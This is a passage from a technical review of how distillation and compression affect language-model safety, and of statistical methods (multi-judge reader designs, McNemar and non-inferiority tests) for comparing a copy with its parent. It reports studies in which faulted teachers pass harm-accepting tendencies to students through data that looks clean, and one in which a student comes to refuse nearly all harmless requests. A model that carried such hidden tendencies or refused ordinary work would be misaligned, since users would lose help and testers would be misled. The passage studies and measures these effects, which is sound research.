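|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
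| None | 4 | 6 | – | 1 | 2 | – |
| Mild | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Moderate | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Strong | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Strongest | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

Qwen teachers passed on their loss of safety behavior at every level in the table, while Llama teachers seemed to do so only above a threshold. A Llama teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests produced a student that complied with only 5%. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training is more robust, but they did not test this. With 100 requests, 5% is not reliably different from the control student's 2%, so a small amount of transfer below the threshold is possible.

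The ratio is also unreliable when the teacher has barely changed. At an even milder setting, the Qwen teacher's rate rose from 4% to 5%, and its student's rate was 7%, compared with 6% for the control. The resulting ratio of 1.00 would mean complete transfer, but each difference is a single response.

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios*, every student started from the same model as its teacher. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) found that an attitude to harm can also pass between different models. Tang and Yen trained one version of Qwen3-32B to be more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and another to be less willing. They had both versions answer the same science and reasoning questions and kept only the correct answers.

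They trained three smaller models on these answers and gave them ManagerBench, in which a model running some operation chooses between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. These are the shares of cases in which two of the students avoided the harm:

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

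Part of this is a change in how readily the students avoid risky actions rather than in how well they distinguish harmful ones, because the students of the harm-avoiding teacher also turned down more actions that risked only property. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model and barely appeared with Granite.

Refusal benchmarks would not have revealed the difference. The Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher had a HarmBench attack success rate of 20.5%, compared with 21.0% for the student of the unaltered teacher. The first student was also slightly safer on SORRY-Bench.

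Inspecting or cleaning the data is not a reliable defense. The two teachers would have chosen different next words at only about 2% of positions, often at ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training narrowed the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. When other models paraphrased all the answers before training, the gap changed in size but never disappeared.

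Both experiments used teachers with a deliberate fault, one so strong that most developers would notice it. They show that harmless-looking data can pass a fault to the student, but they don't measure how often ordinary teachers have faults serious enough to worry about. The student therefore still needs testing even when its training data looks clean.

### When the student writes and the teacher scores

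In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies only probabilities for the words in them. Many developers now use it because the student learns from the kinds of text it will produce.

Traits can pass this way too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that after about 5,000 samples, every student gave its teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than a control student did. In Tang and Yen's version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of cases after training on the harm-accepting teacher's scores and 35.8% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's scores. The gap was about four times as large when the student trained on the teachers' text, although the two experiments used different questions.

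On-policy distillation can also make a student refuse far more than its teacher. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, distilled a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights into one with 1.7 billion, using 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. After training with one objective, the student refused nearly all requests of both kinds.

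That objective compares the two models' probabilities for complete responses. It therefore rewards the student for any opening after which the two models agree, even if the teacher would seldom choose that opening. Strauss and colleagues prove that at each step the student is in effect learning from an altered teacher:

altered probability of *v* ∝ teacher's probability of *v* × exp(−*D*(*v*))

Here *v* is the next token, and *D*(*v*) is the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's continuations after *v*, with the expectation taken under the student. *D*(*v*) is small when *v* starts a refusal, because refusals are short and formulaic and the two models' predictions soon become similar. It is large when *v* starts a helpful answer, which can continue in many ways.

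Suppose, to simplify, that the teacher gives a refusing opening a probability of 0.175 and a helpful one 0.825, and that *D* is 0.5 after the refusal and 5 after the helpful opening. The weights become 0.175 × e^(−0.5) = 0.106 and 0.825 × e^(−5) = 0.0056, so the altered teacher refuses 95% of the time.

Objectives that compare the models one token at a time don't have this bias. When they were used, the student's refusal rates moved toward the teacher's on both kinds of request.

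### Distilled, pruned and quantized models compared

UniComp, the comparison of compression methods by von Rad and colleagues, includes three distilled students, all of them made from their own teachers. Its safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and avoidance of needless refusals, each relative to the original model, which scores 100. Some of the results are:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
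|---|---|---|
| 4-bit AWQ | 98.0 | 93.1 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| 8-bit SmoothQuant | 101.9 | 96.3 |
| Pruning half the weights (Wanda) | 100.7 | 76.7 |
| Pruning half the weights (SparseGPT) | 100.9 | 78.3 |
| Distillation | 84.2 and 86.4 | 71.9 |

The distilled Qwen model kept 92% of the original's score on knowledge tests but only 72% of its safety score. For Llama, distillation did about as badly as GPTQ. The quantized 4-bit Llama files are also smaller, at 5.4 GB compared with about 8.5 GB for the distilled ones.

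A badly damaged model can still get a high safety score. Pruning with Wanda cut Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 76.8% to 19.5% but left its safety score at 100.7.

Across the 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between retained performance and safety was −0.04. With so few combinations, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.45, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. The data rule out a relationship strong enough for a performance score to replace a safety test. The evidence that distillation is worse for safety than other methods is weaker because it comes from only three student models.

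### Small models distilled from reasoning models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, with six smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on its output. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared the six with "before" versions on risky questions in Chinese:

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
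|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 64.2% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The team, from the telecoms company China Unicom, set out to describe how distillation harms safety, but these results are mixed. Refusals fell in four of the six models, and so did harmful answers. The decline was clearer on a multiple-choice test of recognizing risky content, where overall accuracy fell in four models and accuracy on questions about discrimination fell in all six, by as much as 25 points.

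The "before" models were the chat versions of Qwen and Llama, which may not be the versions DeepSeek started from. If DeepSeek started from versions without chat training, the table compares two ways of training a model and doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

R1 would be a poor safety standard for the models distilled from it, because a student could match its teacher perfectly and still be unsafe. Zhang and Lei's team cites a test by Robust Intelligence (a Cisco subsidiary) and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 answered all 50 harmful prompts in a sample.

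Refusal in these students may also be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning settled whether the eight-billion-weight Llama student would refuse, and the same was true of the seven-billion-weight Qwen student of the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests that a student may learn the form of careful reasoning without its function, but a comparison with one other model can't establish that.

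AI developers sometimes argue that people who distill their models without permission copy the abilities but not the safeguards. This is plausible if the copier collects only answers to mathematics and programming questions, though later safety training could make up for the missing refusals. To check the claim for a particular model, a tester would have to compare that model with both the alleged teacher and the model the copier started from. None of the experiments above did this for an unauthorized copy.

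### Distilling refusal on purpose

Distillation can also make a model safer if the teacher demonstrates refusal. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used as the teacher a version of the student altered to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The student wrote answers to just 100 harmful requests, and training then moved its probabilities toward the teacher's for only the 50 tokens most characteristic of refusing.

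| Model | Attack success before | After | General ability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

The attack success rates are averages over seven benchmarks. Both Qwen models improved considerably, but the larger Llama barely changed. The students evidently did not copy their teachers' tendency to refuse everything, since Qwen2.5-7B's answers to ordinary instructions beat those of a much weaker model 94% of the time, compared with 96% before. But ordinary instructions are easy to recognize as harmless, so this is weak evidence of how the students handle borderline requests.

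*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used two teachers to repair models that had lost their refusals through malicious training. The original safe model supplied the probabilities for harmful requests, and the compromised model supplied them for the specialized task it had learned. This generally restored much of the refusal behavior while keeping the skill, though the results depended somewhat on the prompt template.

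Training a student model on a teacher's refusals doesn't always make it safer. Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the safety of three student models by training them on o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts, but all three models' unsafe rates rose. Repeated runs confirmed the increase for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's was within chance variation. Mathematical accuracy also fell by 5 to 8 points.

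The teacher's responses may have been part of the problem. A language model classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as borderline, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject. When the researchers removed the borderline responses and trained again, two of the three students were safer than before distillation. A student may learn from borderline responses to engage with dangerous topics without learning the teacher's judgment about where to stop.

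The students in *SafeSteer* learned from their own text, from a closely related model, and through changes to very few tokens, while the o1-mini students imitated complete responses from an unrelated model in ten languages. Because the experiments differ in so many ways, their results don't contradict each other, but we can't tell from them which difference determines whether the student becomes safer.

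## Separating the variation of judges from the variation of prompts

Most of the experiments above relied on one judge's labels, and another judge might have changed the result. Ferrara's two judges disagreed about the direction of some changes. Kadadekar's second judge mostly agreed with the first, but we can't infer from that how far a third judge would shift the measured difference between a parent and its copy. Radiologists have the same problem with readers of scans and have a standard statistical method for it.

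### Why radiologists use several readers

Suppose one radiologist reads 200 scans with and without a new filter and does better with it. The filter may help radiologists in general, or it may only suit the way she reads scans. Having her read another thousand scans would not settle which is true, because all the results would still come from one reader.

Radiologists therefore run fully crossed studies, in which every reader reads every case under every condition. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six radiologists with 1 to 38 years of experience read 258 examinations unaided and then, after a two-week break, with detection software. Their AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953 with the software. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.013 to 0.050, accounts for variation among both radiologists and patients.

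Crossing also reduces the number of readings needed. A reader who calls too many scans abnormal does so under both conditions, so most of that tendency cancels when the conditions are compared. Most of the effect of a case's difficulty cancels too. Using data from an earlier MRI study, Hillis and Schartz (2018) calculated in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* that eight readers who each read 134 cases under both conditions (2,144 readings) would have about the same statistical power as twenty readers split between the conditions (2,700 readings).

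### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published the most general of the common methods in 1995. It starts from one performance figure, such as an AUC, for each reader *j* under each modality *i* (a way of making or processing the image):

θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- μ is the overall average.
- τᵢ is the effect of modality *i* for the average reader. The study tries to estimate the difference between τ₁ and τ₂.
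- Rⱼ is how much better or worse reader *j* is than average under both modalities.
- (τR)ᵢⱼ is how far modality *i* suits reader *j* more or less than it suits the average reader. Its variance, σ²_TR, is the reader-by-modality variance.
- εᵢⱼ is the error that comes from having only these cases, and from the reader's own inconsistency. Its variance is σ²_ε.

The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases. The model allows three covariances:

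- Cov₁ links the errors of one reader under two modalities.
- Cov₂ links the errors of two readers under one modality.
- Cov₃ links the errors of two readers under two different modalities.

With *J* readers, the variance of the estimated difference between the modalities is

Var = (2/*J*)[σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov₁ + (*J* − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

Rⱼ drops out because a reader's general skill affects both modalities equally. Cov₁ reduces the variance because a sample of easy cases raises the same reader's figures under both modalities. Cov₂ − Cov₃ is the part of the error that readers share within a modality but not across modalities. For example, if the filter leaves a misleading shadow on a few scans in the study, it may mislead everyone who reads the filtered versions. Extra readers would see the same shadows, so this part of the error shrinks only with more cases.

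Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz had reached a similar analysis in 1992 by another route, the jackknife. They left out one case at a time, recalculated the AUC, and turned the change into a pseudovalue for that case:

pseudovalue = *N* × (AUC from all *N* cases) − (*N* − 1) × (AUC without the case)

In the earlier example of three sick patients (rated 9, 7 and 4) and three healthy ones (6, 3 and 2), the AUC was 8/9. Without the sick patient rated 4, the AUC would be 1, so that patient's pseudovalue is 6 × 8/9 − 5 × 1 = 0.33. The pseudovalue for the patient rated 9 is 1.17. The method then treats the pseudovalues as ordinary measurements in an analysis of variance by modality, reader and case. For a plain proportion, such as a refusal rate, each pseudovalue is the original 0 or 1.

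Stephen Hillis later unified the two methods. In a fully crossed study, they are equivalent if they estimate the AUC in the same way and the Obuchowski-Rockette analysis uses the jackknife to estimate covariances. The Obuchowski-Rockette model is more general because it can also use covariances estimated by other methods, such as the bootstrap. Hillis also derived better degrees of freedom, which determine how much wider a confidence interval has to be when there are few readers.

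### Judges as readers and prompts as cases

The design carries over to compressed models as follows:

| Reader study | Test of a compressed model |
|---|---|
| Two modalities | Parent and copy |
| Readers | Judges |
| Cases | Prompts |
| One reader's AUC under one modality | One model's refusal rate, or *d′*, by one judge's labels |
| Repeated readings | Repeated samples |

Every judge labels both models' responses to every prompt, without being told which model wrote each one. Language-model judges don't need the two-week break, because no information carries over from earlier calls.

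A tester can repeat samples by drawing several responses from the model or by asking a judge to label the same response several times. All the judges read the same responses, so random variation in the responses adds to Cov₂ but not to Cov₃, and adding judges won't reduce it. A judge's inconsistency between runs adds only to σ²_ε, which adding judges does reduce. Money is therefore usually better spent on new responses than on repeated labels.

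Take an invented example in which refusal rates are fractions, σ²_TR is 0.0004, σ²_ε − Cov₁ is 0.0003 and Cov₂ − Cov₃ is 0.0001. With four judges,

Var = (2/4)[0.0004 + 0.0003 + 3 × 0.0001] = 0.0005

The standard error is the square root, 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. With eight judges it is 0.019. However many judges the tester adds, it never falls below √(2 × 0.0001) = 0.014. Doubling the number of prompts roughly halves the error variance and the covariances, but leaves σ²_TR unchanged:

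| Judges | Original prompts | Twice as many | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Unlimited | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0 |

Adding more judges does not make up for having too few prompts, or the reverse. With a single judge, the standard error is at least 2.8 points, even with a million prompts.

A σ²_TR of 0.0004 means that judges differ a good deal. Hillis and Schartz show that σ²_TR is half the variance of the true differences that individual readers would find, given unlimited cases. Here, the differences found by 95% of judges would fall within a range of about 11 points. If the average judge found the copy's refusal rate to be 3 points lower, one judge might find a fall of 8.5 points and another a rise of 2.5.

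When there are few judges, the confidence interval also extends more than the usual two standard errors either side of the estimate. By Hillis's formula, four judges in this example give about 8 degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval extends 5.1 points either side. Eight judges give about 38 degrees of freedom, and the interval extends 3.8 points. A measured fall of 4 points would be statistically significant with eight judges but not with four.

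The real values have to come from a pilot study. Hillis and Schartz expect Cov₂ − Cov₃ to be close to zero, relative to the error variance, when two modalities are very similar. This should hold for an 8-bit copy that always writes its most probable token, because most of its responses will be nearly identical to the parent's. Random sampling would make the responses differ more and raise the floor.

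### How language-model judges vary

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured how much of a benchmark score depends on the judge. Three models each answered 80 two-turn questions ten times, and five judges scored every conversation from 1 to 10. The team split the variance of a model's average score into four parts, for *n* questions, *m* responses to each and *K* judges drawn from a pool of *K*_tot:

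Var = σ²_question/*n* + σ²_response/(*nm*) + σ²_residual/(*nmK*) + (σ²_judge/*K*) × (*K*_tot − *K*)/(*K*_tot − 1)

More questions and responses shrink the first three terms but not the last. With one judge and one response per question, the judge accounted for over 94% of the variance.

Much of that variance is general strictness, which cancels if the same judge scores both models, but a judge's tendency to favor one model over another remains. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.80 points higher than Qwen2.5 7B with GPT-5.2 as judge, 0.32 higher with Llama itself as judge, and 0.15 lower with Qwen as judge. A single judge's bias varied by up to 1.7 points across models. A parent and its copy are far more alike than these models, so judges should disagree less about them, but nobody seems to have measured how much less. Qwen also favored its own answers, which is a reason not to use the parent to judge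 its own copy.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) compared ten judge models, each with three levels of detail in the instructions and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges were given the correct answers and marked 600 responses to very hard questions as right or wrong. They were 96.5% accurate on average, and the worst of the 60 combinations was 92.7% accurate. These figures may be too high, because the judges' own verdict counted as the true label wherever at least 90% of the combinations agreed.

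Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that pass a wrong answer, as opposed to failing a right one. Changing the judge model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed instructions lowered it from 81.3% to 52.4%. This is a share of the errors, so its effect on the final score is much smaller. If a judge mislabels a fraction *e* of the answers and has leniency *L*, it inflates the pass rate by

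*e* × (2*L* − 1)

With *e* at 3.5%, a judge with 90% leniency would give a pass rate 2.8 points too high, and one with 34% leniency would give a rate 1.1 points too low. If judges made similar errors when labeling refusals, switching judges could move a refusal rate by about four points with no change in the model. A tester should therefore not compare a copy's refusal rate with a published rate for the parent that came from a different judge.

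Judges are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge the same material three times with the same settings. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when the judges checked summaries for factual errors, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose the better of two conversations. On the conversation task, even the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

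Turning off random sampling makes a judge's verdicts repeatable, but not more accurate. On the summaries, all three judges were slightly less accurate without sampling than in an average sampled run, and the majority verdict of three sampled runs was more accurate than either. Refusals are usually easier to label than the quality of a conversation, so refusal judges may vary less than these did.

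Some responses have no single right label. If a model warns about the dangers of a drug and then gives a rough dose, one careful person may call it a partial refusal and another compliance. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. Researchers usually make human raters pick one label per item, then choose the judge that agrees with them best. Judges chosen this way performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen after raters marked every label they considered reasonable. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results suggest that the choice of judge matters most for unclear cases. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

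### Generalizability theory and the nearest existing study

No published evaluation of language models seems to have used the Obuchowski-Rockette or Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz analysis with language-model judges as the readers. The closest work uses generalizability theory, which researchers in educational testing developed to find out how far a score depends on the questions and the examiners. The textbook chapter *Reliability*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the error variance of a model's score, relative to other models, as

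σ²_rel = σ²_pi/*n*ᵢ + σ²_pr/*n*ᵣ + σ²_pir,e/(*n*ᵢ*n*ᵣ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of items and *n*ᵣ is the number of raters. The three variances describe how models differ on particular items, how they differ with particular raters, and the remaining variation. A "G-study" estimates these variances from pilot data, and a "D-study" uses them to choose *n*ᵢ and *n*ᵣ.

For a refusal rate, this calculation is equivalent to the radiology formula. The reader-by-modality variance is σ²_pr, Cov₂ − Cov₃ is σ²_pi/*n*ᵢ, and the variance of the difference between two models is 2σ²_rel. The radiology method is still useful for an AUC or *d′*, which require more than one prompt to calculate. Generalizability theory makes it easier to add other sources of variation, such as the wording of the judge's instructions.

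Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, came closest to the radiology design. In the main study, up to nine judges scored each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5, using responses from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt settings each). Anand points out that σ²_pr limits the precision of a single judge no matter how many items there are. With 30 items and one judge, the smallest difference the public benchmarks could reliably detect was between 0.58 and 0.71 points. On MT-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues also used, scoring all 80 questions instead of 30 would lower this difference only from 0.63 to 0.54.

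The results depended heavily on which judges Anand counted. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. Given how much all nine disagreed, a 30-item test on MT-Bench would need 25 judges to reach a conventional standard of reliability. With only the six current models, it would need five. A tester should therefore name the judges and explain the choice.

Asking judges to compare two responses directly, instead of scoring each one, helped more than adding judges. With direct comparisons, judges agreed so closely about the ranking of systems that a single judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so judges have to see each pair in both orders. A tester could show a judge the parent's and the copy's responses to a harmful request and ask which gives more help. This would show the direction of a change,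 but not either model's refusal rate.

Anand's study measured the general quality of responses, not safety, and most of the systems it compared differed far more than a parent model and its copy. It also found that stored replies can make judges look more consistent than they are. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were exact copies because the service that relayed requests to the models had stored earlier replies, which made the judges appear perfectly consistent.

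### Whether judges are a sample of anything

An analysis with random readers assumes that the readers are independent draws from a larger population. Radiology studies rarely choose their readers at random, but there are many thousands of radiologists, and they trained in different places. A tester may have only five or ten language models suitable as judges, and these were trained on much of the same text.

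Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how alike they are. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that each had labels from 100 people. If φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges are worth

*n*_eff = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports much the same for product labels, where 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family adds more than another from the same one.

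Replacing *J* with 2.2 in the variance formula would be wrong, because the covariances already account for mistakes that judges share on particular prompts. The formula fails when judges share a bias for or against the copy. Suppose the copy wraps harmful answers in disclaimers more often than its parent does, and every judge tends to mistake such answers for refusals. The judges will agree, σ²_TR will look small, and the copy will look safer than it is.

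When judges partly share a bias, the estimated standard error is too small. In the example with four judges, suppose the true σ²_TR is 0.0004 and any two judges' biases correlate at 0.4. The study measures only how the judges differ from each other, so its estimate of σ²_TR will average 0.6 × 0.0004 = 0.00024. The tester would report a standard error of about 0.020 when the true one is 0.027.

Having few judges also makes σ²_TR hard to estimate. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this with simulated ratings from three judge models, where the 95% confidence interval for the variance in the judges' strictness ran from 0.02 to 4.1. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed.

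The simplest alternative is to treat the judges as fixed. The tester drops σ²_TR from the formula, which lowers the standard error in the four-judge example from 0.022 to 0.017. Hillis and Schartz report that in a study with five readers, detecting an AUC difference of 0.05 took 213 cases with random readers and 126 with fixed ones. With fixed judges, the conclusion applies to new prompts but only to these judges, which may be enough for a company that uses the same judges for every release. Zhu and colleagues also treat judges as fixed, because a judge's biases persist from one test to the next.

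If judges are fixed, the tester can give each prompt to just one of them, in rotation. Zhu and colleagues prove that this cancels the judges' average biases and takes no more labels than using a single judge. In a comparison of parent and copy, the same judge should label both responses to a prompt.

The tester should publish each judge's result and recalculate the average without each judge in turn, a check that *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends during a pilot. If four judges find losses of 3, 4, 3 and 12 points, the average is 5.5 points, but only 3.3 without the last judge. People should then read the responses on which that judge disagreed with the others.

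None of these methods detects a bias that all the judges share. Kishore built such a bias into the simulated ratings by having the judges reward long answers more than people did. The judges' scores were consistent between runs and correlated at 0.88 with the human average. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between judge and human scores with the length of each answer.

The tester needs human labels for both models to find a bias that the judges share. Suppose the judges put the parent's refusal rate at 92% and the copy's at 90%. People then label 200 randomly chosen responses from each model and find that the judges overstated the parent's rate by 1 point and the copy's by 5. The corrected rates are 91% and 85%, so the copy's refusal rate is 6 points lower than the parent's, not 2. Human labels for the parent alone would not have revealed the larger error in the copy's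 rate.

The correction adds its own uncertainty. If the judges were wrong about 6 of the parent's 200 responses and 14 of the copy's, the correction has a standard error of about 2.2 points, as large as the total in the four-judge example. Language-model judges can reduce the number of human labels a test needs, but Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction method can cut that number by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model under test. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language-model judge explicitly checked it against human judgments.

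The sample that people label has to include responses on which every judge agrees, because Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong about 9% of them. Labeling only the responses on which the judges disagree would save money but miss these errors.

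## Showing that a copy is no worse: margins, paired tests and sample sizes

Once the labels are reliable, a tester can count the refusals that a compressed copy loses and gains, but still has to decide what the counts show. Suppose a parent model refuses 485 of 500 harmful prompts. Its 4-bit copy answers 12 of those 485, and refuses 6 of the 15 that the parent answered:

| | Copy refuses | Copy answers |
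|---|---|---|
| Parent refuses | 473 | 12 |
| Parent answers | 6 | 9 |

The refusal rate falls from 97.0% to 95.8%, a loss of 1.2 percentage points. The true loss over all prompts of this kind could be larger or smaller.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

The standard test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, from 1947. It ignores the prompts on which the models agree and looks only at the flips. If compression had no overall effect, each flip would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the test statistic is

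χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*)

Here the test statistic is 6²/18 = 2, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.16. If losses and gains were equally likely, a gap at least this large would occur about 16% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

The χ² formula is an approximation, and *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* advises against using it with fewer than 20 flips. An exact calculation, which treats the flips as coin tosses, gives *p* = 0.24. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version too cautious and recommended a "mid-*p*" version, which counts the observed result at half its probability and gives 0.17 here. The verdict is the same whichever version is used.

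A non-significant difference does not show that the copy is as safe as its parent. Suppose the copy loses three refusals and gains none on a test of 50 prompts. Its refusal rate falls by six percentage points, yet the χ² version of McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.08. If "no significant difference" counted as a pass, a copy that had become less safe would be more likely to pass a smaller test.

McNemar's test is still useful for detecting damage. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it to compressed models by testing only for losses in accuracy. When they quantized the cache and the attention computation of Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy fell by 0.79 points across several benchmarks, with a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.00002. With enough questions, the test can therefore give strong evidence that even a small loss is real.

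### Non-inferiority and equivalence

To show that a copy is good enough, the tester declares the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, before the test. A non-inferiority test then assumes that the true loss is at least as large as the margin unless the data rule this out. The copy passes if the upper confidence bound on its loss is below the margin.

The bound depends on the standard error of the paired difference. With *n* prompts,

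SE = √{[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²]/*n*}

In the example, the standard error is 0.85 points. The one-sided 95% bound is 1.2 + 1.645 × 0.85, or about 2.6 points, so the copy does not meet a 2-point margin. A score interval, which is more reliable with so few flips, gives a slightly higher bound of about 2.75 points. The test hasn't shown that the copy is unacceptable either, because the true loss could be well under 2 points. The result is inconclusive, and the tester needs more prompts.

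Pairing makes the bound much tighter. If the tester treated the two refusal rates as coming from separate sets of prompts, the bound would be 3.1 points. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing more than doubles the apparent uncertainty for a typical benchmark with 50% accuracy and 10% churn.

An equivalence test also rules out a large change in the other direction. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), comes from Schuirmann and Westlake. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* describes it as requiring one test to reject a difference of +*m* or more and the other to reject a difference of −*m* or less. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. In the example, the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 points of loss, so the copy fails this test too.

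A non-inferiority test is usually right for refusals of harmful requests, since nobody would reject a copy for refusing more of them. Needless refusals of harmless requests then need a separate non-inferiority test. An equivalence test suits the stronger claim that a copy behaves the same as its parent.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. Gringras found that ReAct, an agent setup in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The drop was significant (*p* = 0.017), but its 90% interval lay within the study's 2-point margin.

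Careless testing makes it easier for a copy to pass a non-inferiority test. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, warns that delivering treatments badly can hide a real difference between them. In a refusal test, very easy prompts or a judge that labels almost everything a refusal would likewise hide a difference between the original model and its copy. A tester can guard against this by including a badly damaged copy, such as a 2-bit version known to answer harmful requests, and checking that it fails.

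### How many prompts a test needs

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning an equivalence test:

*n* = ((*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β) × √*p*_d / *m*)²

Here *p*_d is the churn, *m* is the margin, *z*₁₋α is 1.645 for a 5% error rate, and *z*₁₋β is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a truly unchanged copy passes. With 12% churn and a 2-point margin, the formula gives 1,855 items.

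Appendix E.1 of Singh's paper derives the first part correctly. Each item contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference, so if the true difference is zero, the variance per item equals the churn. The appendix also explains that *z*₁₋α is the one-sided value because each of the two tests runs at the 5% level. But it does not justify using 0.842 for the power, and this value is too low for an equivalence test.

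Testing against both a loss and a gain takes more items because the copy has to pass both tests. At 1,855 items, an unchanged copy has a 20% chance of failing each test. It would almost never fail both at once, so its chance of failing at least one is about 40% and the power is about 60%. To get 80% power, the chance of failing each test can be at most 10%, which requires a *z* of 1.282. The formula then gives about 2,570 items.

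Singh's numbers are right for a non-inferiority test, which has only one side to pass. The table gives both versions for a 2-point margin, using the median churn that Singh found on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Median churn | Non-inferiority (Singh's figure) | Equivalence, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
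| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
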